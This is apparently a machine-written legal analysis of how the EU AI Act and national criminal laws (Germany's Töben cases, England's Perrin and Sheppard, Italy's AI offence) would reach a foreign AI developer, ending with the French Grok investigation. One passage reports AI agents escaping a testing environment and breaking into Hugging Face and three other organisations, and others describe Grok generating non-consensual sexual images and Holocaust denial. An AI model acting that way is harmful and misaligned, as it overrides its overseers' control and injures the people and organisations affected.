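If Uthmeier charged OpenAI with a part in the killings, he could easily show that the crime occurred in Florida, because the deaths happened there. He would have far more trouble proving that a company in San Francisco had the guilty mind that a homicide charge requires. In September he proposed legislation to create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). He may doubt that existing law is enough, or he may only want a clearer law.

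Virginia and Oregon filed separate civil suits against SpaceX on 23 November 2026 over sexualised images, including images of children, that its chatbot Grok generated without the subjects' consent. French authorities have pursued the same chatbot under criminal law. *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (Chen, 2026) reports that both suits rely on state consumer protection laws. Virginia's complaint alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", as quoted in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

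*Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, ties the suit to Virginia through the "millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X", whom the company allegedly misled about safety. The suit is easier to tie to a particular state than a charge of unsafe deployment, because the people allegedly deceived were in Virginia, wherever Grok ran. The example company could face a similar suit if it had told its New York customers that the model passed its safety test.

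## The EU AI Act: providers outside the Union

The European Union's AI Act can apply to a company in San Francisco that has no office, employee or machine in Europe. It is usually enough that the company's product has reached the Union's market, whereas a New York prosecutor would have to find conduct in the state, or at least an intended effect there. The Act's fines are administrative, so the Commission cannot imprison anyone under it, but a European legislature that wanted to criminalise the supply of unsafe models would probably start from the Act's wording.

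### The links in Article 2

The Act treats models and systems separately. The model is what the example company trained in Texas. A system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a tool for accountants. A company that develops either and puts it on the market under its own name is a provider, and an organisation that uses a system in its work is a deployer.

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* sets out who has to comply. Its main entries are:

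- Point (a): providers that place systems or general-purpose models on the Union market, or put systems into service in the Union, wherever those providers are established.
- Point (b): deployers established or located in the Union.
- Point (c): providers and deployers established or located outside the Union, where the output of their system is "used in the Union".

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of Article 2 but did not change these points. It is the first set of formal amendments to the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

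Point (a) covers the example company for both its model and the chatbot it runs on that model. A Paris bank whose staff use the chatbot is a deployer under point (b). Point (c) covers cases where the product stays abroad. For example, a firm in Chicago might build a recruitment tool on the example company's model, use it to rank job applicants for an employer in Lyon, and email the employer the ranking. Nobody in Lyon has access to the tool, but the employer uses its output there, so the Chicago firm has to comply with the Act.

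Point (c) does not cover the example company, because it mentions only systems and the company supplied a model. This matters because the Act's duties on the gravest risks apply to models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If only a ranking reaches Lyon, the company has none of these duties to the EU. If the company runs its own chatbot, point (c) does cover it, because a chatbot is a system, but only for the rules on systems.

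### Output that nobody expected in Europe

Critics of point (c) object that a company cannot foresee where people will use an output. Suppose the Chicago firm uses AI to write a market report for a client in Ohio, and the client forwards it to a colleague in Milan. The output is now in use in the Union, so the Act, read literally, covers the firm, even though it has no European customers and no way to stop the email.

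The usual reply is that the legislators had a narrower case in mind. Recital 22, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes a European company that sends work to a contractor abroad to avoid the rules, and refers to output "intended to be used in the Union". On that reading, the Act covers the recruitment firm, which knew its ranking was for use in Lyon, but not the firm that wrote the Ohio report.

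This is a sensible reading, but the word "intended" is missing from the article, and EU courts use recitals to interpret an article, not to override its text. Parliament and the Council could have added the word when they amended Article 2 in July 2026. The omission is tolerable in a law that regulators enforce with fines, because they can choose not to act on the Ohio report. It would be much harder to defend in a criminal statute, since European human rights law requires that people be able to foresee what conduct is criminal. A legislature that used point (c) for a crime should write the intention into the definition of the offence.

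### What counts as reaching the market

Point (a) depends on two definitions. "Making available on the market" means supplying a system or model in the course of business, whether for payment or free, so that others can use or distribute it in the Union. "Placing on the market" means doing so for the first time. The example company therefore places its model on the market once and keeps making it available for as long as people in the Union can use it.

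Neither definition mentions a server. A company that uses a server in Virginia to answer a user in Paris is supplying the Union market. It probably isn't supplying that market if it uses a server in Ireland to answer a user in Seoul, because the customer is in Korea. Tanzania's computer crime law would produce the opposite results, as would the narrower reading of "operating" in New York's AI law.

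Recital 97 of the Act says that providers can place models on the market through software libraries, APIs, direct downloads or physical copies. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models give nine examples, including offering a model through an API or a cloud computing service, copying it onto a customer's own machines, and building it into a chatbot on a website. Giving customers access to a model in the EU is therefore enough to place it on the market there, whereas the verb "supply" in the British image-generator offence leaves it unclear whether access is enough.

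Under one of the examples, a model can count as placed on the Union market even if the company uses it only internally. The internal process must either be essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights in the Union.

The guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with the main training run, and some of the Act's duties begin then too. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold. Since companies plan their computing power in advance, the example company might have to notify the Commission before its engineers in Texas begin training. The duty arises from the plan to sell in Europe, so a company that trained the same model only for American customers would not have to give notice.

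It is less clear when a model is placed on the market. The guidelines refer readers to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on EU product law. Under that law, an online offer aimed at customers in the Union can count as making a product available before anyone buys it. By analogy, the example company places its model on the market on Tuesday, when it opens the gateway to Europeans, rather than on Wednesday, when the first user in Paris types a question. However, the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, and Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) describes them as useful on this subject but "not in themselves sufficient". The Commission also acknowledges that they are not legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

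The word "first" would cause a problem in a national criminal law. Suppose France made it a crime to place an unsafe model on the Union market, and the example company launched in Germany in June and in France in July. Because the first supply on the Union market took place in Germany, the company could argue that the French launch did not place the model on the market, and so no part of the crime occurred in France. A law against making the model available would avoid the problem, because the company does that in France every day after the July launch.

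### Open, restricted and forbidden access

The result depends on how the company sells access. If a software firm in Lyon uses the example company's open API to build a tool for accountants, the example company is the provider of the model and the Lyon firm is the provider of the system. If the software firm is instead in Chicago and sells the tool in France, the European Commission treats the model as placed on the Union market once the tool is placed there. The example company then has a model provider's duties even if it has never dealt with a European. Whether New York's law covers the equivalent case is open to argument, and Illinois's filing rule probably does not cover it.

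The result depends on the tool itself reaching Europe. If the Chicago firm keeps the tool in the United States and sends only the tool's output to Lyon, the guidelines' rule does not apply, and the gap in point (c) leaves the model's developer outside the Act.

Suppose the company considers its model too dangerous for an open API and gives access only to 30 approved organisations, including a bank in Munich. The definition does not require an offer to the public, and the guidelines count a copy on a single customer's machines as placing the model on the market, so one European bank is probably enough. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A Munich laboratory that checks the model for flaws and reports back could reasonably claim this exclusion, but a bank that pays to use the model on its own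 network could not, even if the company described that use as testing.

If all 30 organisations are American and use the model only in the United States, the company has placed nothing on the Union market. Whether the Act covers a restricted model may therefore depend on a customer list that outsiders cannot see. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission declined in September 2026 to comment on which versions of the leading models were available in the EU.

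In the last variant, the example company's terms forbid any use in Europe, but the Chicago firm sells its tool in Paris anyway. The guidelines excuse the company if it has excluded distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", including as part of other firms' systems. The Chicago firm then becomes the provider of both the model and the tool.

This is fair to a developer whose customer broke a promise, but it puts the safety duties on the wrong firm. The Chicago firm would have to document training it did not do and reduce systemic risks in a model whose weights it has never held. In practice, it could only stop selling the tool. That might be enough for the regulator, which aims to keep the model out of Europe unless someone takes responsibility for it.

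The passage leaves open whether the developer has to enforce its exclusion. A developer could write "no use in the EU" into its terms and then bill the Chicago firm every month for traffic from French addresses. That would resemble BitMEX's supposed departure from the American market, and the Commission could reasonably argue that an exclusion the developer knowingly ignores is not unequivocal. A criminal version of the rule should state whether enforcement is required, since the developer's guilt would depend on it.

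### A representative in the Union

Article 54 requires a model provider outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative there before placing a model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documents, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Providers of free and open-source models do not need a representative unless the model poses a systemic risk.

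The representative gives the regulator someone to contact without having to ask American officials for help, though Article 54 does not make the representative pay the developer's fines. Because the representative has to be in the Union, a developer that never appointed one arguably committed that omission there, under the rule on failures to act that came up in *Auernheimer*, even if everyone responsible was in San Francisco. The argument does not identify a particular member state, because the developer could have chosen a representative in any of them.

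### What the Commission can do, and has done

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks and recall a model from the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that evaluation can take place before release. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that placed a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

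Article 99 sets fines for AI systems of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million for a prohibited practice, and up to 3% or €15 million for most other violations.

The Act doesn't require a model to pass a particular test, so the example company would not break EU law merely because its model failed one. But the failure would be strong evidence that the company had not reduced a systemic risk it knew about, and the Commission could act on that evidence before anyone was hurt.

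On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says they showed that the Office expects providers to have appointed a representative already, though his firm sells that service. Cornelißen reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

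The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that one OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, while an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office wrote to the companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting on these questions on 24 November, and the Commission does not appear to have fined either company by early December.

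*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents. One obvious reason for doubt is that the Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market. If the OpenAI agent ran on a model that nobody in Europe could yet use, the company could say that the break-in happened during excluded testing. The Commission could reply that an agent loose on the internet is operating in real-world conditions, or that the model had already reached the Union market in some form. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same model throughout its life. They also include cyberattacks and a model's theft of its own weights among the serious incidents that providers of the riskiest models must report.

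The same dispute could arise over a model that the example company keeps in San Francisco and that only its own staff can use. The market test works well for a product on sale but poorly for a danger that arises before the sale. An offence of releasing an unsafe model would have the same weakness if it used the same test.

The Commission's inspection powers also end at the Union's border. For a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, the Omnibus lets AI Office officials enter business premises, examine records and question staff, but only at premises "located in the Union". For the example company, that means at most a data centre in Ireland. If the company refuses to comply with a formal decision, the Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. The Commission gets more leverage from its control over the market than it would from any search,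 because the company could lose its customers in 27 countries. The Office's unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### What member states may add

The fines under Articles 99 and 101 are administrative. Officials impose them on companies without involving a criminal court, and the EU's Court of Justice reviews the Commission's decisions. The Commission therefore needs to show only that the product reached the Union market, not in which city the infringement took place, and it can act for the whole Union.

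Article 99 requires member states to lay down penalties for infringements of the Act, and according to a recital in the Omnibus, these may be "of a criminal nature". The recital concerns two new prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026. They forbid placing on the market, putting into service or using a system that generates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these rules if its system is meant to generate such material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly does so and lacks reasonable safeguards.

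That last part comes close to the crime of deploying an unsafe model. A provider can infringe the prohibition before anyone has made a forbidden image, because the infringement is supplying a system without adequate safeguards. If a member state made it punishable by prison, it would be an endangerment offence with "placing on the market" as its conduct element.

The Commission's AI Office has exclusive power to enforce the Act against a chatbot whose maker also built the model, as the example company did. The Commission has the same exclusive role for general-purpose models. A French regulator could therefore fine a French firm that built a tool on someone else's model, but not the example company for its own chatbot. The Omnibus provides that the new prohibitions do not prevent prosecution under other criminal laws, but it also requires member states to respect *ne bis in idem*, the rule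 against punishing someone twice for the same conduct. A large fine from the Commission could therefore block a later prosecution.

National criminal laws outside the Act would again raise the question of where the crime occurred. Italy, for example, has planned its own AI offence, and French prosecutors have used existing criminal law against an American AI service. In those cases a court has to find a link with Italy or France, because a link with the Union market is not enough.

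### Targeting, effects and risk

Other laws apply different tests to foreign companies. Article 3(2) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers organisations outside the Union that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. An offer must be aimed at people in the Union. Under recital 23, a website that people in France can open is not enough, but prices in euros or a reference to French customers may show that the company intended to serve them.

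This targeting rule is easier to predict than "output used in the Union", because it depends on what the company does. If the example company advertises in Paris and takes payment in euros, it is targeting the French market. If it blocks French IP addresses and a student gets in through a VPN, it has not offered her the service, though the rule might still cover the company if it tracked what she did. Targeting has a weakness as a test for unsafe models, because a model can cause harm in places where the company does not market it. Someone in Chicago could use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon even if the company had never sought European customers.

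South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers that sort of case. Article 4 applies the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. This adopts the effects doctrine without requiring that the effect be large or intended. The example company's release in San Francisco affects users in Seoul, so the Act applies even though no machine in Korea runs the model. The Act also requires large foreign providers to appoint a representative in Korea.

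The law's breadth matters less because its penalties are light. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. If violations carried a prison sentence, the lack of any threshold would be much harder to defend, and other countries would be more likely to protest.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 regulates online services that have "links with the United Kingdom". A service has such links if it has a significant number of British users or if Britain is one of its target markets. It also has them if people in Britain can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them. Parliament wrote the Act for search engines and for sites where users share content, so it fits AI models awkwardly. But the last of these links is the closest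 existing match for an endangerment offence, because the risk to people in Britain can establish it without any marketing or injury there.

The link to Britain exists only if people in Britain can use the service. Someone in Seoul who used the example company's model to attack British computers would not create that link. The wider clause that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative proposed for a British frontier AI law would cover the attack.

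| Law | Example company with an open API | A user gets past a genuine block |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered, for its model and its chatbot | Probably not under point (a), but point (c) covers the chatbot if read literally |
| GDPR | Covered where it handles the personal data of people in the Union | Not covered by the rule on offers, but possibly by the rule on monitoring |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Covered | Covered if read literally |
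| UK Online Safety Act | Has the link, if it is the kind of service the Act regulates | Has the link only if the service poses a material risk of significant harm |

The British law is also the only one of the four that itself creates criminal offences for the companies it regulates and their managers. The offences include knowingly giving false information to Ofcom, the regulator, and can apply to acts outside the UK. Collecting a penalty abroad can be difficult. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information, and the site's lawyer said it would not pay.

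## Töben: whether an offence of creating danger has a place of effect

A prosecutor in Munich or Milan who charged the example company with a crime would start from the national criminal code. Many codes cover a crime if the conduct or its result took place in the country. Under section 9 of the German Criminal Code, a crime occurs where the offender acted or, for an omission, should have acted. It also occurs where a result "belonging to" the definition of the offence occurred, or where the offender meant that result to occur.

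*Volksverhetzende Inhalte im Internet* (Schiemann, 2018) gives the easy case of a cyberattack from abroad that damages a computer in Germany. It is harder to say where an offence of creating danger occurs.

German lawyers distinguish two main kinds of endangerment offence. An abstract endangerment offence punishes conduct that the legislature presumes to be dangerous, so the prosecutor does not have to show that anyone was at risk, while a concrete one requires proof of real danger. The German Criminal Code has both kinds for drunk driving. Under section 316, driving while unfit through drink is a crime even on an empty road. Section 315c sets a heavier penalty for a drunk driver who thereby endangers another person or valuable property.

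### The website in Adelaide

Fredrick Töben was born in Germany, emigrated to Australia as a child and became an Australian citizen. He ran the Adelaide Institute and published English-language articles denying the Holocaust on its website, which was hosted on a server in Australia. The German authorities arrested him when he visited Germany, according to Ibold (2020), in *Transnational Jurisdiction for Cybercrimes de lege lata and de lege ferenda*.

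A court in Mannheim sentenced Töben to ten months in prison in November 1999. It convicted him of insulting Holocaust survivors and disparaging the memory of the dead, and of incitement (*Volksverhetzung*) for an open letter he had sent to recipients in Germany, including a Berlin magazine. It did not convict him of incitement for the web pages, because he had written and uploaded them in Australia and the court thought an abstract endangerment offence could not have a result. As far as the court could establish, the only internet user in Germany who had opened the website was the police officer investigating it.

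In *1 StR 184/00* (12 December 2000), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) disagreed about the web pages. Its decision depended on the requirement in section 130, the incitement law, that the statements be suited to disturbing the public peace. A trial judge has to check whether the particular statements were suited to doing so, and the defendant can try to show that they were not, but nobody has to prove that the peace was in real danger. The court called this an "abstract-concrete" offence, halfway between the two drunk-driving crimes. Because the legislature had written the danger into the definition of the offence, the court treated the danger as a result. That result occurred where the articles could have their dangerous effect, which was Germany.

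Since it was amended in 1975, section 9 has required a result that belongs to the definition of the offence. Many scholars concluded from this wording that offences without a harmful outcome no longer had a place of result. The BGH replied that the amendment had only clarified that the result must be closely connected with the offence. It relied on the purpose of section 9, which is to apply German law when conduct abroad harms or endangers something in Germany that the offence exists to protect.

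The judgment would be of limited use against the example company. A ban on deploying a model that has failed its safety test is purely abstract, like section 316, and the court expressly left open whether such an offence has a place of effect even after the danger has led to harm. A legislature that wanted to rely on *Töben* would have to ban deploying a model "in a manner suited to endanger life", or something similar. The court also justified the prosecution under international law on the basis of the special connection between Holocaust denial and Germany. Töben's articles were almost entirely about Germans, and he wanted Germans to read them. The company wants German customers too, but its model has no such connection with Germany.

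The court treated insult differently because that offence requires a result: someone must perceive the insult. That result occurred when the investigating officer read the page. If an officer in Munich got the example company's model to give a dangerous answer, the officer would have useful evidence but would not have put anyone in danger.

### The court changes course

In 2011 a man opened a YouTube channel from a computer in the Czech Republic and uploaded pictures of swastikas. The channel stayed up for at least three months, and at least two people in Germany looked at it. A court in Coburg convicted him under section 86a of the German criminal code, which makes it a crime to display such symbols in public. In *3 StR 88/14* (19 August 2014), another panel of the BGH acquitted him on that charge.

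The panel classified section 86a as an abstract endangerment offence without a result. It held that a result is a change in the outside world that is separable in space or time from the act. A place where the abstract danger could become real, or already has, does not count as a place where a result occurs. On this reasoning, an injury in Munich would not bring the example company's launch within a German offence of purely abstract endangerment, because the injury would not be part of the offence's definition.

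The panel also rejected other arguments for placing the conduct in Germany. A person acts where he is physically present, and the distance at which others can perceive the act is not part of the act. For the same reason, the location of the server he uses does not matter. If the example company's executives approve and order the launch in San Francisco, a German court applying this rule would place their conduct there, even if the model ran in Frankfurt. Ibold notes that some scholars reject the point about servers.

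It also did not help prosecutors that people in Germany had retrieved the pictures. A court can sometimes attribute to a sender the acts of people who carry an item into Germany, but the panel found nobody whose acts it could attribute in a purely technical transmission. In *Töben*, the court had already expressed doubts about treating a download as the publisher's act. An AI company's answers also reach users by purely technical transmission, so German law gives little support to the argument that the company acts wherever a user reads them.

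Prosecutors might instead argue that the man should have taken the pictures down once he was back in Germany. The BGH answered that he had no duty to do so, because uploading them abroad had not been an offence under German law. An AI statute could impose a duty to withdraw a model after a failed test. If an executive living in Berlin ignored that duty, the omission would take place in Germany.

The court accepted that people might now cross the border to upload such material, and said that the legislature could close this gap.

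The same panel made two further decisions. One, the BGH's *3 StR 449/15* (2016), concerned a German woman who denied the Holocaust in a talk in Switzerland to an audience that included many people from Germany. The panel held that being suited to disturb the peace is not a result, which directly contradicts *Töben*. It upheld her conviction for incitement under section 7 of the code, which covers a German who commits a crime abroad if the act is also punishable there, as it was in Switzerland.

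A panel that departs from another panel's ruling normally has to consult that panel first. The third panel said it did not need to, because since 2014 it alone had heard appeals in incitement cases. It also left open whether *Töben*, as an internet case, was different. The BGH's *3 StR 167/18* (2018) concerned a German who ran an internet radio station from his home in Switzerland. Of its 66,483 listeners, 61,602 were from Germany. Those facts would have been ideal for an argument based on effects, but the court again relied on the defendant's nationality and did not discuss whether the offence had a result in Germany. Ibold infers that the case law has changed. That is probably right, but the 2018 decision is weak evidence by itself, because the court needed only one basis for applying German law.

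Nationality would rarely bring the example company's conduct under German criminal law. Section 7 could cover a German executive who approved the model, but only if California also made the approval a crime.

### Should danger count as a result?

Scholars who support the *Töben* approach argue that an abstract endangerment offence has a result wherever the danger could arise. Legislatures create these offences to protect people earlier than a law against injury would, so it seems perverse if this stronger protection doesn't cover acts committed abroad when the law against injury does. Web content is also accessible everywhere, so an offender could otherwise avoid the law by making a short trip abroad to post it.

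In 2014 the BGH drew the opposite conclusion from the first argument's premise. It reasoned that because these offences criminalise conduct so early, a state has good reason not to apply all of them to conduct abroad, especially in view of international law. In 2016 it added that the *Töben* approach merges the question of whether conduct threatens the peace with the question of whether German law applies. Section 130 protects only the peace in Germany, so if a threat to that peace is also the result that makes German law applicable, a court that finds such a threat has already decided jurisdiction.

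Ibold sides with the later decisions, mainly because of the wording of section 9. She argues that if an offence's definition requires only certain behaviour, there is no separate result. She adds that a rule based on accessibility would require every internet user in the world to follow German criminal law, although countries disagree about what people may say. The critics suspect national overreach, as the title of Roggan's *Am deutschen Rechtswesen soll die Welt genesen* shows by adapting an old nationalist slogan about Germany healing the world.

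The free speech argument is weaker for AI, since hardly any government thinks its citizens have a right to a model that helps make nerve gas. But the objection to a global standard still applies. If Germany, France and South Korea each required a different safety test, a company could pass two of them and still commit a crime by launching its model in California. The argument from wording applies to AI as much as to speech and seems to give the better reading of section 9, and a legislature that wants to cover foreign launches can do so explicitly in the statute.

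The German government's 2020 bill, as Ibold describes it, extended the propaganda laws on incitement and banned symbols to acts abroad if the content is accessible in Germany and the offender is German or has his livelihood there. The legislature enacted a version of it that took effect in January 2021. That law covers the man who drove to the Czech Republic, but it would not cover Töben, an Australian living in Australia. A similar rule for AI would not cover the executives in San Francisco.

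A second bill that Ibold discusses would have made it a crime to run an online marketplace for illegal goods. It was also an abstract endangerment offence, but it would have applied to operators abroad if the goods on offer could enable crimes in Germany, for example because the operator aimed them at German residents. This is a better model for an AI law, because its reach abroad depends on the danger rather than the offender's nationality. The bill's explanatory memorandum did not discuss the limits that international law sets, and the memorandum for an AI bill would need to.

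### The English cases

English judges have dealt with very similar offences without asking whether danger is a result. In *R v Perrin* (2002), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a French citizen living in Britain for publishing an obscene web page. An American company ran the site, and a police officer had opened the page in London. An article is obscene if it tends to deprave and corrupt the people likely to see it, so the prosecution did not have to prove that the page had corrupted anyone. The law's definition of publishing includes transmitting electronically stored data, and on that basis publication took place in England when the officer downloaded the page.

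Perrin argued that the prosecution should have to show that the major steps towards publication had taken place in England. The court rejected this because publishers would then operate from countries unlikely to prosecute them. The German court saw the same risk in 2014 and left it to the legislature to address.

In *R v Sheppard and Whittle* (2010), a case about racist material on an American server, the court instead applied a "substantial measure" test, which came from a 2004 case, *R v Smith (Wallace Duncan) (No 4)*, according to LCCSA's *R v Simon Guy Sheppard : R v Stephen Whittle* (2010). The server was in Torrance, California, according to SCL's *The Internet and Criminal Jurisdiction* (2010), and the charge did not require proof that the material had stirred up hatred in anyone. Apart from storing the files, the men had done nearly everything in England. The court also noted that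 they meant people in the United Kingdom to read the material and offered printed copies from there, according to the case summary *Sheppard and Another, Regina v* (2010).

A German court would have reached the same result in *Sheppard*, because both men were in England when they acted. The two countries differ over *Perrin*. Under *Perrin*, an English court trying the man with the YouTube channel on comparable facts could have found that he published the swastikas wherever someone opened the page.

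If the UK banned companies from providing access to an unsafe model, and the example company had users in London, a prosecutor could use *Perrin* to argue that the company provides access where the user receives the answer. The comparison is imperfect because the page that reached the officer was itself the obscene article, while the user in London may receive a harmless answer. *Sheppard* would help the prosecutor less, for the same reasons as Canada's similar test. Perrin, Sheppard and Whittle all lived in Britain, so neither case establishes that an English court would try a foreign supplier with no one in the country.

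If the offence did not require an injury, an injury in London would not change the analysis much, because the test concerns the activities that make up the crime and the injury would not be one of them. Prosecutors could use the injury to show why the case mattered to England, but they would do better to charge an offence that has injury as an element.

### Italy's offence of omitting safety measures

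Italy has chosen a concrete endangerment offence. The Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), the country's general AI law, delegates to the government the task of creating offences of failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing AI systems, putting them into circulation or using them professionally. The failure must lead to concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state. The offences can cover negligence as well as intent.

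*Il governo vara i decreti sull'intelligenza artificiale. L'Italia prima in Europa* (Petroni, 2026) reports that the Italian cabinet gave preliminary approval to two decrees under that law on 10 June 2026. *Governo, ok Cdm a decreti su IA* (Sky TG24, 2026) lists civil and criminal liability among their subjects. On 7 August, *Intelligenza artificiale, arrivano i primi reati specifici* (Troccoli, 2026) reported that AI offences were entering the Penal Code, with penalties of up to ten years in prison. It describes them as covering people who develop, modify or use high-risk systems without adequate safeguards. The EU's AI Act uses "high-risk" for systems in fields such as recruitment and medicine. If the term has the same meaning here, the example company's general chatbot might fall outside the offence until someone adapted it for such a use.

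Under Article 6 of the Penal Code, a crime counts as committed in Italy if any part of the act or omission took place there, or if the resulting event occurred there. The example company would have taken its safety measures in San Francisco, so the omission is most naturally located there. A prosecutor in Milan would therefore rely on the resulting event. The delegation requires danger to follow from the omission, which fits the wording of Article 6 well. If the danger arose in Milan, Italy could apply its law without deciding where the company deployed the model.

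It would also not matter whether the company had Italian users. If someone in Seoul used the model to disable equipment at a hospital in Milan, the patients would be in danger in Italy. The reference to state security may extend the offence further, because a threat to the Italian state could count as danger in Italy even if the person behind it was abroad.

But the Italian offence, like Canada's lapsed draft, would not apply to the launch alone. It would not be complete until someone in Italy had been in danger.

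### "And thereby causes danger to persons"

Suppose Germany banned the deployment of a model that had failed its safety test. This offence would resemble section 316. If someone deployed the model from San Francisco, the only conduct would be there, and the offence would have no result in Germany. Adding the words "and thereby causes danger to persons" would make the offence resemble section 315c, and danger to someone in Munich would become a result element. According to *Töben*, it is largely undisputed that a concrete endangerment offence occurs where the danger arose, and the courts did not question this in the later decisions.

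In the rifle example, the second country had nothing to prosecute when the bullet hit a tree. If the bullet had passed a few centimetres from a hiker's head, that country could have prosecuted the shooter under a law against endangering people, even though the hiker was unhurt.

| Offence | Nobody hurt yet | Someone injured in the prosecuting country |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: deploying a model that failed its test | No German result | Still none, under the 2014 decision |
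| Germany: deploying it in a way "suited to endanger life" | German result under *Töben*, but not under the 2016 decision | No change, as the injury is not part of the offence |
| Germany: deploying it "and thereby causing danger to persons" | German result only if someone in Germany was in real danger | German result, if the deployment caused the danger |
| England: providing access to it | Arguable under *Perrin*, doubtful under *Sheppard* | Little change |
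| Italy: omitting safety measures, with concrete danger | Italian result only if someone in Italy was in real danger | Italian result, if the omission caused the danger |

If someone were injured, German prosecutors could also charge the executives with negligently causing bodily harm. This is an ordinary result offence, so it would occur in Germany if the victim was there. Many American states similarly base jurisdiction on a result element. France has a separate rule for some online crimes.

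The extra words make the offence harder to prove. For dangerous driving, German courts require something like a near-accident, in which only chance prevented harm. A drunk driver leaves witnesses and skid marks, but a near miss involving an AI model may leave only a conversation on a server in Virginia. The prosecutor would need to find the person who was in danger, establish what the model told the user, and show that the user acted on it, because even many dangerous answers would prove only that the model could cause danger if nobody followed them.

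Causation is even harder to prove. Suppose a user in Munich mixes chemicals on the model's instructions and the fumes nearly kill a neighbour. The company's lawyers would say that the user chose to mix them and could have found the recipe in a library. They would also ask which test the model had failed. If the deployment was illegal because the model had failed a test on cyberattacks, that flaw had nothing to do with the fumes, and the "thereby" requirement might not be met. Under the shorter offence, a prosecutor could prove the case with the test report and the release order.

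If danger is part of the crime, the prosecutor may also have to prove that the executives foresaw the danger or were negligent about it, not only that they knew about the test. Italy's inclusion of negligence makes this easier, and ignoring a failed test is good evidence of negligence.

A legislature could enact both offences, as Germany did for drunk driving. A developer in Berlin would then be guilty as soon as it released the model, while one in San Francisco would be guilty under German law only after someone in Germany had been in real danger. Developers in Berlin would complain, correctly, that until then the law treated their foreign competitors more leniently for the same launch.

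## The Grok investigation: French criminal law applied to an American AI service

French prosecutors are investigating an American company over forbidden material that its AI model generated, whereas the defendants in the German and English cases wrote or chose the material themselves. The model is Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI built and offers through his social network X. France has no offence of deploying an unsafe model, so the investigation concerns what Grok produced and how X operates. It is still the closest real case to a French prosecution of the example company, because the people in charge were American and many users were in France.

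### From X's algorithm to Grok

The case began before Grok was part of it. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) traces it to two complaints filed on 12 January 2025. In one, Éric Bothorel, a member of the National Assembly, alleged that biased algorithms were distorting what X's users saw. A director of cybersecurity in the French public administration filed the other. The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit began investigating that month, and in July the prosecutor's office formally opened a criminal investigation into X and its managers.

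Prosecutors extended the investigation to Grok in November 2025, after it posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus". Later Grok posts withdrew the claim and pointed to the historical evidence of mass murder (Petrequin, 2026, *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity”*). On 2 January 2026, Bothorel and another deputy, Arthur Delaporte, told prosecutors that Grok had produced thousands of sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. According to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*, prosecutors added the allegations to the existing case and said the offence carried up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine.

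On 3 February, gendarmes searched X's Paris office with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. Prosecutors also summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, who was X's chief executive from May 2023 to July 2025, to "voluntary interviews" on 20 April, but neither came. On 6 May the public prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, opened a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge. She asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies (X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and X AI) under formal investigation.

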